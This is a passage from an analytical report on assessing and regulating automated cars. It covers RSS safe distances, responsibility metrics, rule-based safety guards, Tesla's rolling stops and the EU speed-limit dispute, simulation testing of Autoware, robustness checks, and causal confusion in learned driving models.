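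RSS has similar formulas for cars driving towards each other, where both must be able to stop, and for cars side by side, where each must be able to cancel its sideways movement before they touch. A situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response". If they were already side by side and one drifted over, they must stop moving sideways towards each other. If they were in the same lane and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. Where a building or a parked van blocks the view, the car must allow for someone coming out from behind it at a reasonable speed.

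Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that if everyone always responds properly, nobody collides. The proof starts with cars at safe distances and shows step by step that whenever a situation becomes dangerous, there is still just enough room for the proper response to work. The guarantee is weaker for a single RSS car among human drivers, covering only that it will not cause a crash.

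Both promises depend on the sensors measuring distances and speeds correctly, the road having enough grip for the rear car to brake at b_min (which at 4 m/s² rules out ice), and the front car slowing no faster than b_max. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, a rear car that had kept the full 56.5 metres but braked at only 4 m/s² could still run into it at about 51 km/h. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, add that people in mixed traffic may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out, so they consider RSS a poor fit for roads that automated cars share with human drivers.

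A car can also be blameless under RSS when a careful driver would blame it. Suppose an automated car at 72 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a drifting plastic bag. The driver behind is keeping the recommended two-second gap, reacts in one second, brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the automated car at about 23 km/h. Under RSS, the fault lies entirely with the driver behind, who was 40 metres back when the required gap was 56.5 metres. The car in front may brake at up to b_max with or without a reason. A careful driver would have recognised the bag or eased off, and British prosecutors treat braking without good cause as an example of inconsiderate driving. A developer could therefore report that its fleet had never caused a crash under RSS, even if its cars kept getting hit from behind because they braked for litter.

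### Counting the moves a car takes away

George and colleagues propose a different measure, which does not depend on a safe distance or even on a collision. They count how many safe moves one road user leaves to another, and compare this with the number there would have been if the first had done what was expected. They call the measure feasible action-space reduction. For the effect of car A on car B, it is:

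(B's safe moves if A does what is expected − B's safe moves given what A does) ÷ B's safe moves if A does what is expected

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if A was assertive and took options away from B, and negative if A was courteous and gave B more room. If A leaves B with no safe move, the score is 1, and A is fully responsible for B's situation.

In the simplest example, two cars are on a short lane divided into cells. Car 1 is on the left, with little room behind it, and car 2 is on the right. Both are expected to stay where they are, which would leave car 1 with four safe moves and car 2 with six. Instead, each moves one cell towards the other and they collide. Car 1's move cuts car 2's safe moves from six to five, a score of 1/6, or 0.17. Car 2's move cuts car 1's safe moves from four to three, a score of 0.25. Car 2 is more responsible for the collision because car 1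 had less room to begin with.

Now suppose the lane is one-way and both cars are expected to move one cell to the right. Car 1 did that, so its score is zero. If car 2 had done so too, car 1 would have had five safe moves. It had only three, so car 2's score rises to 0.4. The movements and the collision are unchanged, but now only car 2 is responsible, because it went the wrong way.

This measure can capture harm that crash counts miss. A car that creeps towards the woman with the pram takes away some of her ways of crossing, even if it never touches her. But the measure counts every move equally, so losing the chance to stop scores no worse than losing the chance to speed up. It also assumes that everyone knows the whole scene, and somebody has to supply the expected moves. At a stop sign, these would have to come from something like Rule 171, with its "safe gap". The measure covers only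 causal responsibility, so a car that swerves round a child and forces another car to brake would score as assertive, although its driver did nothing wrong.

### Using rules to correct a learned driver

Explicit rules may be more useful for checking a learned system than for fully describing good driving. Waymo's cars have an onboard layer that does this checking, but the company has published little about how it works. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a simpler layer and measured its effects.

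TFv6 is a network trained by imitation that drives from cameras, lidar and radar. A guard added between the network and the car's controls leaves the network's weights unchanged. Many times a second, the guard applies five rules to the network's own perception of the scene and turns each rule into a limit on the throttle and brakes or on the steering. If the network's command is within all the limits, the guard passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the nearest command within them.

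The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance like that of RSS. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, √(2·b·d), where b is the braking rate and d is the distance left. With 20 metres left and braking at 4 m/s², this speed is 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. If the car is going faster, the guard brakes. It also brakes for solid objects that radar detects on the planned path, even if the network does not recognise them.

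The test used 100 pairs of short routes in a simulator, each with a rare hazard. In each pair, one route showed the hazard with familiar objects and layouts, and the other changed the objects' appearance and positions. Each route was run three times. The collision and speed figures below are for the unfamiliar scenes.

| | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
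| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Halving the collisions with pedestrians is a large gain from five rules and no retraining, but the counts are small, at roughly 9 collisions instead of 19 over 300 runs. Differences between the two set-ups might also account for part of the change, because the figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves.

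However, the guarded car drove too slowly on nearly every route and ran out of time more often. Its overall driving score, which rewards progress, barely changed, at 80.0 against 79.5 without the guard. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute this to the score, which they say treats a cautious stop too much like a crash. Their criticism is fair, but a car that keeps stopping holds up the traffic behind it and can block a fire engine, and their test covered neither problem.

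The guard can veto a command but cannot plan a better route. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard found no safe way forward and stopped the car there. The simulator recorded a timeout and no collision, but on a real road a careful driver would have moved out of that lane.

The main attraction for an authority is that engineers can trace each correction to a rule. If the guard braked for the woman with the pram, the log would show that the pedestrian rule applied and how far away the network had estimated her to be, but not why the network would have driven on. If the network had failed to detect her, the camera-based part of the guard would have missed her too, leaving only the radar check.

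### Tesla's rolling stops

A guard can enforce traffic law strictly, but should it? In October 2020, Tesla gave some customers software that let their cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars did this only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and turned the feature off with a software update.

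Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. Many human drivers do the same. Stopping distances partly support his claim, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly stops in under two metres. The manoeuvre would also satisfy RSS, as long as the car gave way to everyone it should.

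The regulator argued that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. This argument is strongest for people the car has not detected, because Tesla's conditions did not protect them. A full stop gives the car time to look again and shows a waiting pedestrian that it has given way.

Another question was who may relax the rule. Idaho's legislature has let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs since 1982, and other state legislatures have followed. Tesla, however, made its own exception and put it into tens of thousands of cars. Because its engineers had written the exception explicitly, the regulator could easily find it and Tesla could easily remove it. If a network had instead learned rolling stops from human drivers, an inspector would have to measure the car's speed at the line to detect them.

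### Tesla and Europe's speed limits

The current dispute in Europe concerns driver assistance, which still requires a person to watch the road. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under an EU exemption for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Its "speed offset" feature let drivers set the car's maximum speed up to 50% above the detected limit, so it could do 45 km/h in a 30 km/h street. Another feature, "contextual max speed", adjusts the maximum to the surroundings, including the speed of other traffic.

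According to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration wrote on 30 April to the EU committee that will vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving software. It recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits. The Administration argued that letting automated systems systematically break the limit "risks undermining the legal framework" and the safety benefits expected from automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, which casts Sweden's vote, had also raised concerns but was still working out its position in June.

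The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, makes the more specific legal objection that the Dutch exemption did not cover a default that raises the maximum speed above the limit. UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance (and is unrelated to the Highway Code's Rule 171), forbids systems from letting drivers set such a default, according to a paragraph quoted in the Czech report *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* from Auto.cz. On contextual max speed, ETSC argues in Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* that other drivers' speeding could become a justification for the car's own.

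According to InsideEVs, Tesla responds that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Danish and Estonian officials likewise stress that the driver remains responsible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN meeting in September 2023, carmakers wanted drivers to choose the speed because a car may misread a sign, road markings can be ambiguous, and traffic has to flow. Another speaker argued that differences in speed between vehicles on the same road lead to more crashes.

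Cars sometimes misread signs, so drivers need a way to overrule them. ETSC had already proposed one at the same UN meeting, in which the system keeps to the limit it detects and the driver can press the accelerator to go faster. The driver then has to act each time to exceed the limit, instead of choosing a setting once and forgetting it. The argument about traffic flow has some force on a motorway but much less on a 30 km/h street, where the people most at risk are on foot and a car doing 45 km/h has 2.25 times the braking distance of one doing 30.

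In October, Germany agreed to support approval if the car exceeded the limit by no more than 10%. Its transport ministry reasoned that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. This cap greatly reduces the danger, since braking from 10% over the limit takes only 21% more distance than braking from the limit. It does not answer ETSC's legal objection, because driving 10% over the limit is still speeding. Police often ignore small excesses too, but to allow for inaccurate instruments and human lapses. A car that aims for 33 in a 30 zone uses up that allowance and leaves no margin for errors.

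Removing both speed features would not necessarily make the software obey the law. In a Belgian test published in September, in which Auto.cz notes that neither feature was in use, the software repeatedly recognised 30 km/h signs and ignored them, and tried to overtake cyclists where Belgian law forbids it. A regulator can order a company to delete a setting, but a learned tendency to speed needs retraining or a safeguard that enforces the limit.

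If the same software drove with nobody at the wheel, the defence that the driver is responsible would also no longer apply, and in Britain the company behind the software would be responsible for the speeding.

By early December 2026, the EU committee had not voted. Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* reports that its meeting had moved from 1 to 15 December, and TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that the draft agenda lists a "possible vote" for the first time. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany supports it, while France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects the software, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it lapse too. If the EU authorises the software, the Commission must propose changes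 to Regulation 171 to accommodate it, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out. Those changes would also apply to other carmakers.

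## What driving tests and simulation can show

A test drive in Belgium revealed that Tesla's software repeatedly ignored 30 km/h signs. Most learned behaviour can be discovered only by testing, so an authority has to put the car in a situation and see what it does. The result describes how one version of the software behaves in that situation, but the authority also wants to know about all other versions and situations.

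### Simulators, tracks and roads

Testers usually start from a scenario, a description of a traffic situation with some values left open. If the scenario is another car cutting in, for example, the open values might be that car's distance ahead and its speed. Each set of values gives a different test case, so one scenario can produce thousands.

In a simulator, a developer can run all of those cases overnight, and crashes hurt nobody. On a track, a real car meets dummies of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The dummies ride on robot platforms low enough for a car to drive over, and instruments measure positions to about a centimetre (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025). The tyres, brakes and sensors are real, but each case takes time to set up, so testers run far fewer than in a simulator.

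Supervised tests on public roads expose the car to real people and local signs. Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, a report from an EU research project, consider these tests important partly because road systems and traffic laws differ between European countries. However, dangerous events are rare, and testers cannot stage them among the public. If the supervising driver brakes for a pedestrian, the test also does not show whether the car would have braked by itself.

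The United Nations' assessment method combines all three kinds of test with audits and with monitoring after approval. A co-chair of the group that drafted the new UN regulation said that it relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks in tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

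### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator is credible for a purpose if its results are close enough to what would happen on the road. It has to reproduce how the car moves, what its sensors receive and how other people behave. Engineers can check the car's movement by driving the same manoeuvre on a track and comparing the results with the simulation. A simulator that reproduces the movement accurately may still be no help in finding out whether a camera can detect a pram at dusk.

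Under an EU proposal to clarify the draft UN regulation, virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must also demonstrate the credibility of their track and road tests. This is sensible because physical tests can also involve simulation, such as using a dummy on a platform in place of a person.

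Other people's behaviour is probably the hardest part to simulate. A group led from the University of Michigan built simulated traffic that follows patterns in recorded driving, but recordings contain very few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. The researchers adjust these chances until the mix of crashes resembles the real one.

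The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, so the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, so it does not show that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to an automated car that stops for no visible reason.

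### A driving test for Autoware

In *Part II*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this simulator to assess Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system popular with researchers. They treated it as a black box, without needing to know how it works inside. They gave it the true position of everything around it instead of simulated camera images, so the results concern only its decisions. A real car that also had to detect its surroundings would probably do worse.

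The first half of the assessment resembles a human driving test and covers 14 behavioural competencies. Liu and colleagues grade each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, and set most of the boundaries from recordings of human drivers. For cut-ins they used 11,701 recorded examples:

| Risk level | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 |
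| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 |

Suppose a car moves in ahead of the automated car, travelling 5 m/s slower. To avoid a collision, the automated car must slow by 5 m/s before it closes the gap of d metres, which requires braking at 5²/(2d) m/s². That is 1.25 m/s² for a gap of 10 metres (low risk), 2.5 m/s² for 5 metres (medium risk) and 5 m/s² for 2.5 metres (high risk). A gap of 1.5 metres requires 8.3 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver on a dry road.

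This calculation assumes that the car brakes instantly. According to Liu and colleagues, drivers who expect to brake typically take 0.7 seconds to do so. In that time, a human driver would close 3.5 metres and hit the car that was 2.5 metres ahead. Some high-risk cases may therefore demand more than a careful and competent driver could manage.

The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the high-risk ones most densely. Each case runs three times because the system may behave differently between runs. A collision in any run fails the case, and a single failed case fails its competency and therefore the whole test.

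Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It responded without a collision to cars cutting in, cars drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians on a crossing, stopped cars partly blocking the lane and traffic lights, and it followed another car safely. It failed the other eight:

| Failed competency | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping out away from a crossing | 78 of 99 |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 109 of 153 |
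| Car turning left across its path | 165 of 297 |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 102 of 222 |
| Turning right | 36 of 111 |
| Merging into a roundabout | 8 of 120 |
| Car turning right into its path | 6 of 216 |
| Turning left across traffic | 7 of 273 |

The first figure is alarming because the car's normal speed in that scenario was only 18 km/h. When an oncoming car drifted over, Autoware never steered out of the way. But it gets the same verdict for turning left, where 266 of 273 runs were free of collisions, as for hitting most pedestrians. The rule has the advantage that a developer cannot explain away a collision, but an authority using it would still need the numbers behind each verdict.

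Three runs are also too few for a system whose behaviour varies between runs. A car that crashes in 10% of attempts at a particular case will complete three attempts without crashing 73% of the time.

### Making rare dangers common

The second half of the assessment estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts, among traffic that differed on every lap. In ordinary traffic nearly all of this driving would have been uneventful, so estimating a crash rate near the human one would have taken hundreds of millions of miles. Liu and colleagues instead used importance sampling, in which they made dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common and corrected for this afterwards.

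Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes on a tenth of those trips and on no others. It crashes on average once per 100,000 trips, so a tester who simulates 1,000 ordinary trips will almost certainly see no crashes.

1. The tester changes the simulator so that a dangerous cut-in happens on half of all trips.
2. In 1,000 trips there are now about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes.
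3. Each crash gets a weight, which is the natural probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the test: 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.
4. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001, or one crash per 100,000 trips.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. In the Michigan simulator, other drivers choose an action at every moment, so the weight for a whole lap is the product of the ratios for all those actions.

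However, the estimate is unbiased only for the simulator's traffic. If dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 1,000 but the simulator includes them on only one in 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. The method also uses a model of human driving to estimate which actions are dangerous, so it will not make situations that people find easy more common. If a learned system fails in those situations, the tester may need a very long run to see the failures.

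Autoware had 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed roughly 1,000 times as often. Modest errors in the traffic model could not explain a gap that large, but they would matter a great deal for a system whose measured crash rate was 20% lower than the human rate.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid an entering car and then got stuck. It stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. When it had right of way, it did not slow for cars that were clearly not going to yield, which led to several crashes.

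On the university's test track, the researchers ran Autoware in a real Lincoln surrounded by virtual traffic, and it had crashes like those in the simulator. This gives some support to the simulator results, although the test again bypassed perception. The researchers also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its supervised driving software in ten cases, five with a dummy car turning across its path and five with a dummy child stepping out. The car passed all ten. Liu and colleagues rightly present this only as a demonstration, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time.

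### From passing a test to driving acceptably

Autoware's results were bad enough to settle the matter. A good result is harder to interpret. Suppose another system passes all 14 competencies and has a low simulated crash rate. A developer might argue as follows:

1. The system passed the tests.
2. The test scenarios represent the road.
3. The pass criterion captures what matters about the driving.
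4. The version that passed is the version that will be deployed.
5. The developer did not tune the system to the tests.
6. So the system will drive acceptably.

Each of premises 2 to 5 can be false while the first is true.

The Michigan scenarios are set in daylight and fair weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph, and cover types of crash that made up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. A developer can fairly seek approval for those conditions alone, and the tester can add scenarios. But even within those conditions, the tests cover only a sample of cases, so Liu and colleagues' claim of 95% confidence in a competency depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases.

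The assumption is reasonable for a system that brakes according to a simple formula, but Autoware's behaviour shows the risk of relying on it more widely. Autoware got stuck in the roundabout when the two cars were in a particular relative position, but not when they were positioned slightly differently. Researchers have tried to close such gaps by testing under more conditions and by calculating what happens between the tested conditions.

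### Faulty sensors and bad weather

*S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024), a framework developed mainly at Oxford, tests whether a system still drives well when something goes wrong. The tests, run in the CARLA simulator, block part of the camera's view, add noise to its image, switch off some of the lidar's beams, falsify the car's position and speed, and change the weather. The system drives the same route under each disturbance.

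The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic offence. If there are several versions of a disturbance, such as three kinds of weather, only the worst score counts. This is a good rule for safety, since good driving in drizzle should not offset a crash in a downpour. Dividing the worst score by the normal one gives the share of its normal performance that the system keeps under the disturbance.

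Omeiza and colleagues applied this to three research systems that had done well in public competitions:

| | LBC (2020) | NEAT (2021) | InterFuser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
| Average of worst scores | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Share kept with camera noise | 47% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Share kept with camera partly covered | 24% | 15% | 93% |
| Share kept in bad weather | 22% | 72% | 24% |
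| Average share of route completed under disturbance | 28% | 33% | 52% |

Camera noise made the driving system NEAT almost useless, which a test with only clean images would not have revealed. InterFuser's score barely dropped when part of its camera's view was covered but fell by three quarters when the image was noisy, so a system can be robust to one camera fault and not to another.

LBC kept 99.9% of its score with a faulty speedometer or faulty satellite positioning, but that score was very low even without a fault. A car that drives equally badly with and without a fault counts as perfectly robust by this ratio. Omeiza and colleagues warn about this and advise reading the ratios alongside the driving score and the share of the route completed.

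All these results come from a single simulator, and the systems tested are far weaker than commercial ones. The framework is more useful as a list of conditions that an authority could require a developer to test. However, it covers only particular amounts of noise and kinds of weather, and the car may fail in conditions between those tested.

### Proving what happens between test cases

Researchers can calculate how some simple networks behave at every intermediate strength. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small networks in CARLA to steer a car at a constant 20 mph, two for a highway and two for a city road. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions and the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. A car failed if its centre strayed more than 2.19 feet from the middle of the lane, because part of the car would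 then be outside the lane.

Their method has four steps:

1. At many points along the route, capture a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same position.
2. Define every blend of the two as clear + s × (foggy − clear), where s runs from 0 to 1.
3. Pass the whole range of blends through the network at once, and calculate limits that its steering cannot exceed.
4. Average the possible steering errors along the route, and compare the result with the steady error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

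The third step is called bound propagation. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x − 0.6 and replaces negative results with zero. If x can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, the result must lie between 0 and 0.4, which can be worked out without trying every x. Repeating this through all the layers gives limits on the steering. These limits may be wider than the true range but never narrower, so if they fall within tolerance, the steering is proved to stay within tolerance too. The calculation took a few minutes to cover 133 positions on the city road, each with its own strength of fog.

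On the highway, the calculation matched every test drive. On the city road, it did not certify the more broadly trained network in fog or at night, even though that network had completed all its laps. Ghalan and colleagues found specific patterns, with the strength changing from one position to the next, that push the average error past the tolerance, so this was not a false alarm caused by loose limits. It remains unclear whether real fog would ever follow such a pattern.

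The city-road network trained only in clear conditions had a calculated error of 69% of the tolerance in full fog, so a check of that condition alone would have passed it. In partial fog, at a blend of 0.41, the error rose to 101%. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at a blend of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed at conditions between the test cases.

The driving results do not fully support this. The network left its lane on every lap, but those laps were in full fog and full low sun, where the calculation put the error within tolerance. A peak in the error at some other strength cannot explain these departures. The car may have left its lane because, once it had drifted, it saw the road from positions where nobody had captured images. Nobody has yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

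The method proves only that, for every blend of the captured images at the captured positions, the disturbance will not shift the network's average steering by more than the tolerance. But a blended image differs from what a camera would record in lighter fog, and a half-strength night image mixes daylight with the beams of the car's own headlights. Averaging can also hide a large error in one direction followed by a large error in the other. One network received a certificate for low sun on the city road, but its car used up the entire 2.19-foot margin when it drove there.

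The proof does not cover speed or pedestrians, and the method could not represent rain because it was too random. The largest network had about 100,000 units, which is tiny by commercial standards, and larger networks need more computation. An assessor would also need the network's weights, which a developer may not want to share. Within those limits, the proof covers a continuous range of conditions without assuming that similar cases turn out alike, which no number of test drives can do.

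### What the pass mark leaves out

The third premise is that the pass criterion captures what matters. Autoware's results on one of the competencies it passed give good reason to doubt this. In that scenario, a car in the next lane drifts over in front of Autoware. Autoware did not collide in any of its 108 runs, but by the study's classification, it drove aggressively in 55 of them before the conflict was over. The gap to the other car shrank to less than a fifth of its initial size. In 31 runs, Autoware's front end passed the other car's rear, so the two were partly side by side.

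Autoware was not entirely at fault, because the other car caused the conflict and often started less than two metres ahead, which would have been uncomfortably close for any driver. In the 30 low-risk runs, the gap never became that small. Autoware also began braking within 0.2 seconds every time, but it usually braked gently, even when the cars were very close. None of these details can be seen in a result reported only as a "pass".

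Autoware's other passes also need a closer look. It stopped for every pedestrian on the crossing and usually waited at least two seconds after the person had cleared its path before moving into that space. In 6 of 150 runs it waited less than a second, and the pedestrian would have felt the car move off right behind them. When following another car, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, which is safe but would hold up a busy street.

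A test could fail a car for leaving too little room. Liu and colleagues measure these margins but do not let them affect the verdict. They point out that near misses make other road users hesitate, while excessive caution can lead to rear-end collisions. One reason to be careful about failing cars on their margins is that somebody has to set the thresholds, and the one-fifth figure is an engineering choice that is not based on a study of human drivers. An authority could run a reference driver model, or a panel of skilled drivers, through the same cases and ask the developer to explain any run in which its car left much less room than the model or panel did.

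The criterion also largely leaves out traffic law. Only one of the 14 competencies, the one with the traffic light, tests compliance, so a car that regularly drove at 45 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit could pass the other 13 if it never hit anything.

### Which version passed

After Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout fault, Autoware's developers fixed it. That is a success for testing, but the published crash rate describes an earlier version of the software. A good result also goes out of date whenever a developer retrains its network.

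UN Regulation 156, on software updates, does not deal with this well. Wijbenga and colleagues explain that it requires a manufacturer to identify which systems an update could affect, but not to analyse how the update might change an intelligent system's behaviour. In the earlier example of retraining to reduce needless braking near a bus stop, the developer could correctly list the driving network as affected without discovering that it now yields later to people with prams.

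Developers can answer that simulated tests are easy to repeat. Rerunning the 783 Michigan cases for each release is a reasonable minimum, and would catch an update that broke one of the tested skills, but not one that changed behaviour in a situation the tests never covered. It would be better to run the old and new versions through a large store of recorded situations and examine every case in which they act differently, even if neither crashes. The developer would then find the case of the woman at the kerb even if nobody had written a test for it.

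A test that gives the planning software perfect information about the car's surroundings evaluates only that software, so it cannot replace a test of the whole car with its cameras and lidar.

### Tuning to the test

A developer that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. Some preparation is harmless, since a car that learns to stop for child dummies should also stop for real children. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that developers could fine-tune a system to react to standardised dummies but not to pedestrians who dress and look different. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the test in effect becomes part of the training if engineers keep retraining the system until it passes a fixed set of cases.

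The newer European rules make this harder because they do not limit authorities to a few fixed tests. Random traffic, like that in the Michigan laps, also prevents a developer from training a system for particular encounters. But a system trained at length in the same simulator could still learn how its artificial drivers behave and exploit habits that real drivers don't have.

The UN's confirmatory tests, which the assessor selects, offer only partial protection. Under the EU proposal, the assessor may consider the maker's description of the system and the claims in its safety case when choosing scenarios. This is a sensible way to check those claims, but it could steer the assessor away from whatever the maker overlooked. An authority could keep some scenarios secret, run them in a simulator the developer has never used, and replace them once the developer has seen the results. It would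 have to tell the developer enough about a failure to fix the underlying problem, but this would make the scenario less useful as a test.

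## Whether the vehicle acts for good reasons and can explain them

A car can pass a fair test for a reason that doesn't hold on other streets. Suppose a developer trains a model on recordings from a city where every primary school happens to have green railings. The drivers in the recordings slowed down there because of the children, but training pushes the model to slow when those drivers did, whatever cue it uses. The railings are large and still, which makes them easier to detect than children, who are small and often half hidden behind parked cars. The model therefore learns to slow for green railings.

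An authority then tests the car outside ten of the city's schools at home time, and it slows at all ten.

| | Green railings | No green railings |
|---|---|---|
| Children near the road | Slows | Does not slow |
| No children | Slows | Does not slow |

All ten tests fall in the top left cell, where there are both children and green railings, so a model that slowed for children would do the same. The difference appears only in the other cells, where the car passes children at full speed at a school with a brick wall and slows at a tennis club with green railings when no children are there.

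Researchers call it causal confusion when a model learns to act on something that coincided with the driver's action but was not a reason for it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that brakes near a particular building because drivers in the recordings often braked there. It also cites an early study in which models trained by imitation relied on a brake-indicator light, which comes on because the driver is braking and so cannot be a reason to brake.

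Some background cues are good reasons to act. A careful driver slows at a school sign even when no child is in sight, because one may run out. The sign is a good cue because highway authorities put such signs near schools everywhere, whereas green railings indicate a school only in that city.

### Does it matter why the car slowed?

One view is that the reason does not matter as long as the car slows. A child outside any of the ten schools is equally safe whichever cue the model used. Courts do not usually ask about human drivers' motives either. A driver who slows outside a school only because she fears a speed camera has driven properly. Under the British draft principles, vehicles are also judged by their behaviour.

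The opposing view is that reasons predict behaviour in new situations. Anyone who knew the woman's motive would expect her to speed past a school that has no camera. An authority cares about the ten tests only as evidence of how the car will drive later, and they are poor evidence if the car slowed because of the railings.

Defenders of the conduct view can fairly answer that speeding past the brick-walled school is also conduct, which the authority could catch by testing there. An authority that could watch the car in every situation it will ever meet would not need to know its reasons. But it can test only a sample, and nobody would think to change the railings without suspecting that they mattered. A thousand more tests at schools with green railings would not reveal the problem. Guo and colleagues make the general point that if a misleading cue accompanies the real cause in all the data,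 nobody can tell them apart from the data alone. Someone has to change one without changing the other, or bring in outside knowledge.

The railings model also fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control, even on a day when it drives perfectly, because the car would not have responded to the children if they had been somewhere else.

Parents at the ten schools have no complaint about how the car drove there, but that does not justify approving it for other schools. The case for approval rested on the false assumption that the car slowed for children.

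### Three things called explanation

Suppose the car passes the brick-walled school at 48 km/h and a parent asks the company to explain. The company could offer any of these:

- **A record** of what happened, such as the car's speed, its position and what its sensors detected.
- **A causal account** of what produced the model's output. Here, the model slows for green railings and there were none.
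- **A justification**, which gives the parent reasons why the driving was acceptable, or admits that it was not.

A record of what the car did, an explanation of why it did it, and a justification for it can each exist without the others. A complete log of the trip would contain every camera image but still not show that railings mattered. Engineers could discover the dependence on railings in a simulator without any record of this trip, and their finding would give the parent no reason to accept what happened. When the car slows at a school with railings, the company can truthfully say that slowing near children is right, which is a good justification even though the car slowed because of the railings.

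Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, guidance published by the University of York, want automated vehicles to explain to anyone, from passengers to accident investigators, what they detected, planned and did. They connect this to accountability because people need an explanation they can understand before they can assign responsibility. In one user study they describe, the only group whose positive comments about trust increased afterwards was the one that learned why the car had not done something else.

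Omeiza and Kunze distinguish tests of whether people find an explanation helpful from tests of whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the system works. They note that research on driving has mostly used the first kind. Those tests are useful for designing a passenger's screen, but people may also trust a false explanation, so an authority that wants to predict the car's behaviour needs tests of faithfulness.

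### Finding what the model relied on

Attribution methods try to find what causes a model's output by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied such a method to three end-to-end models that plan a path from six cameras in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*. They divided the images into small regions and searched for those that mattered most. A region scores highly if the model plans nearly the same path with little else visible, and a very different path when the region is hidden.

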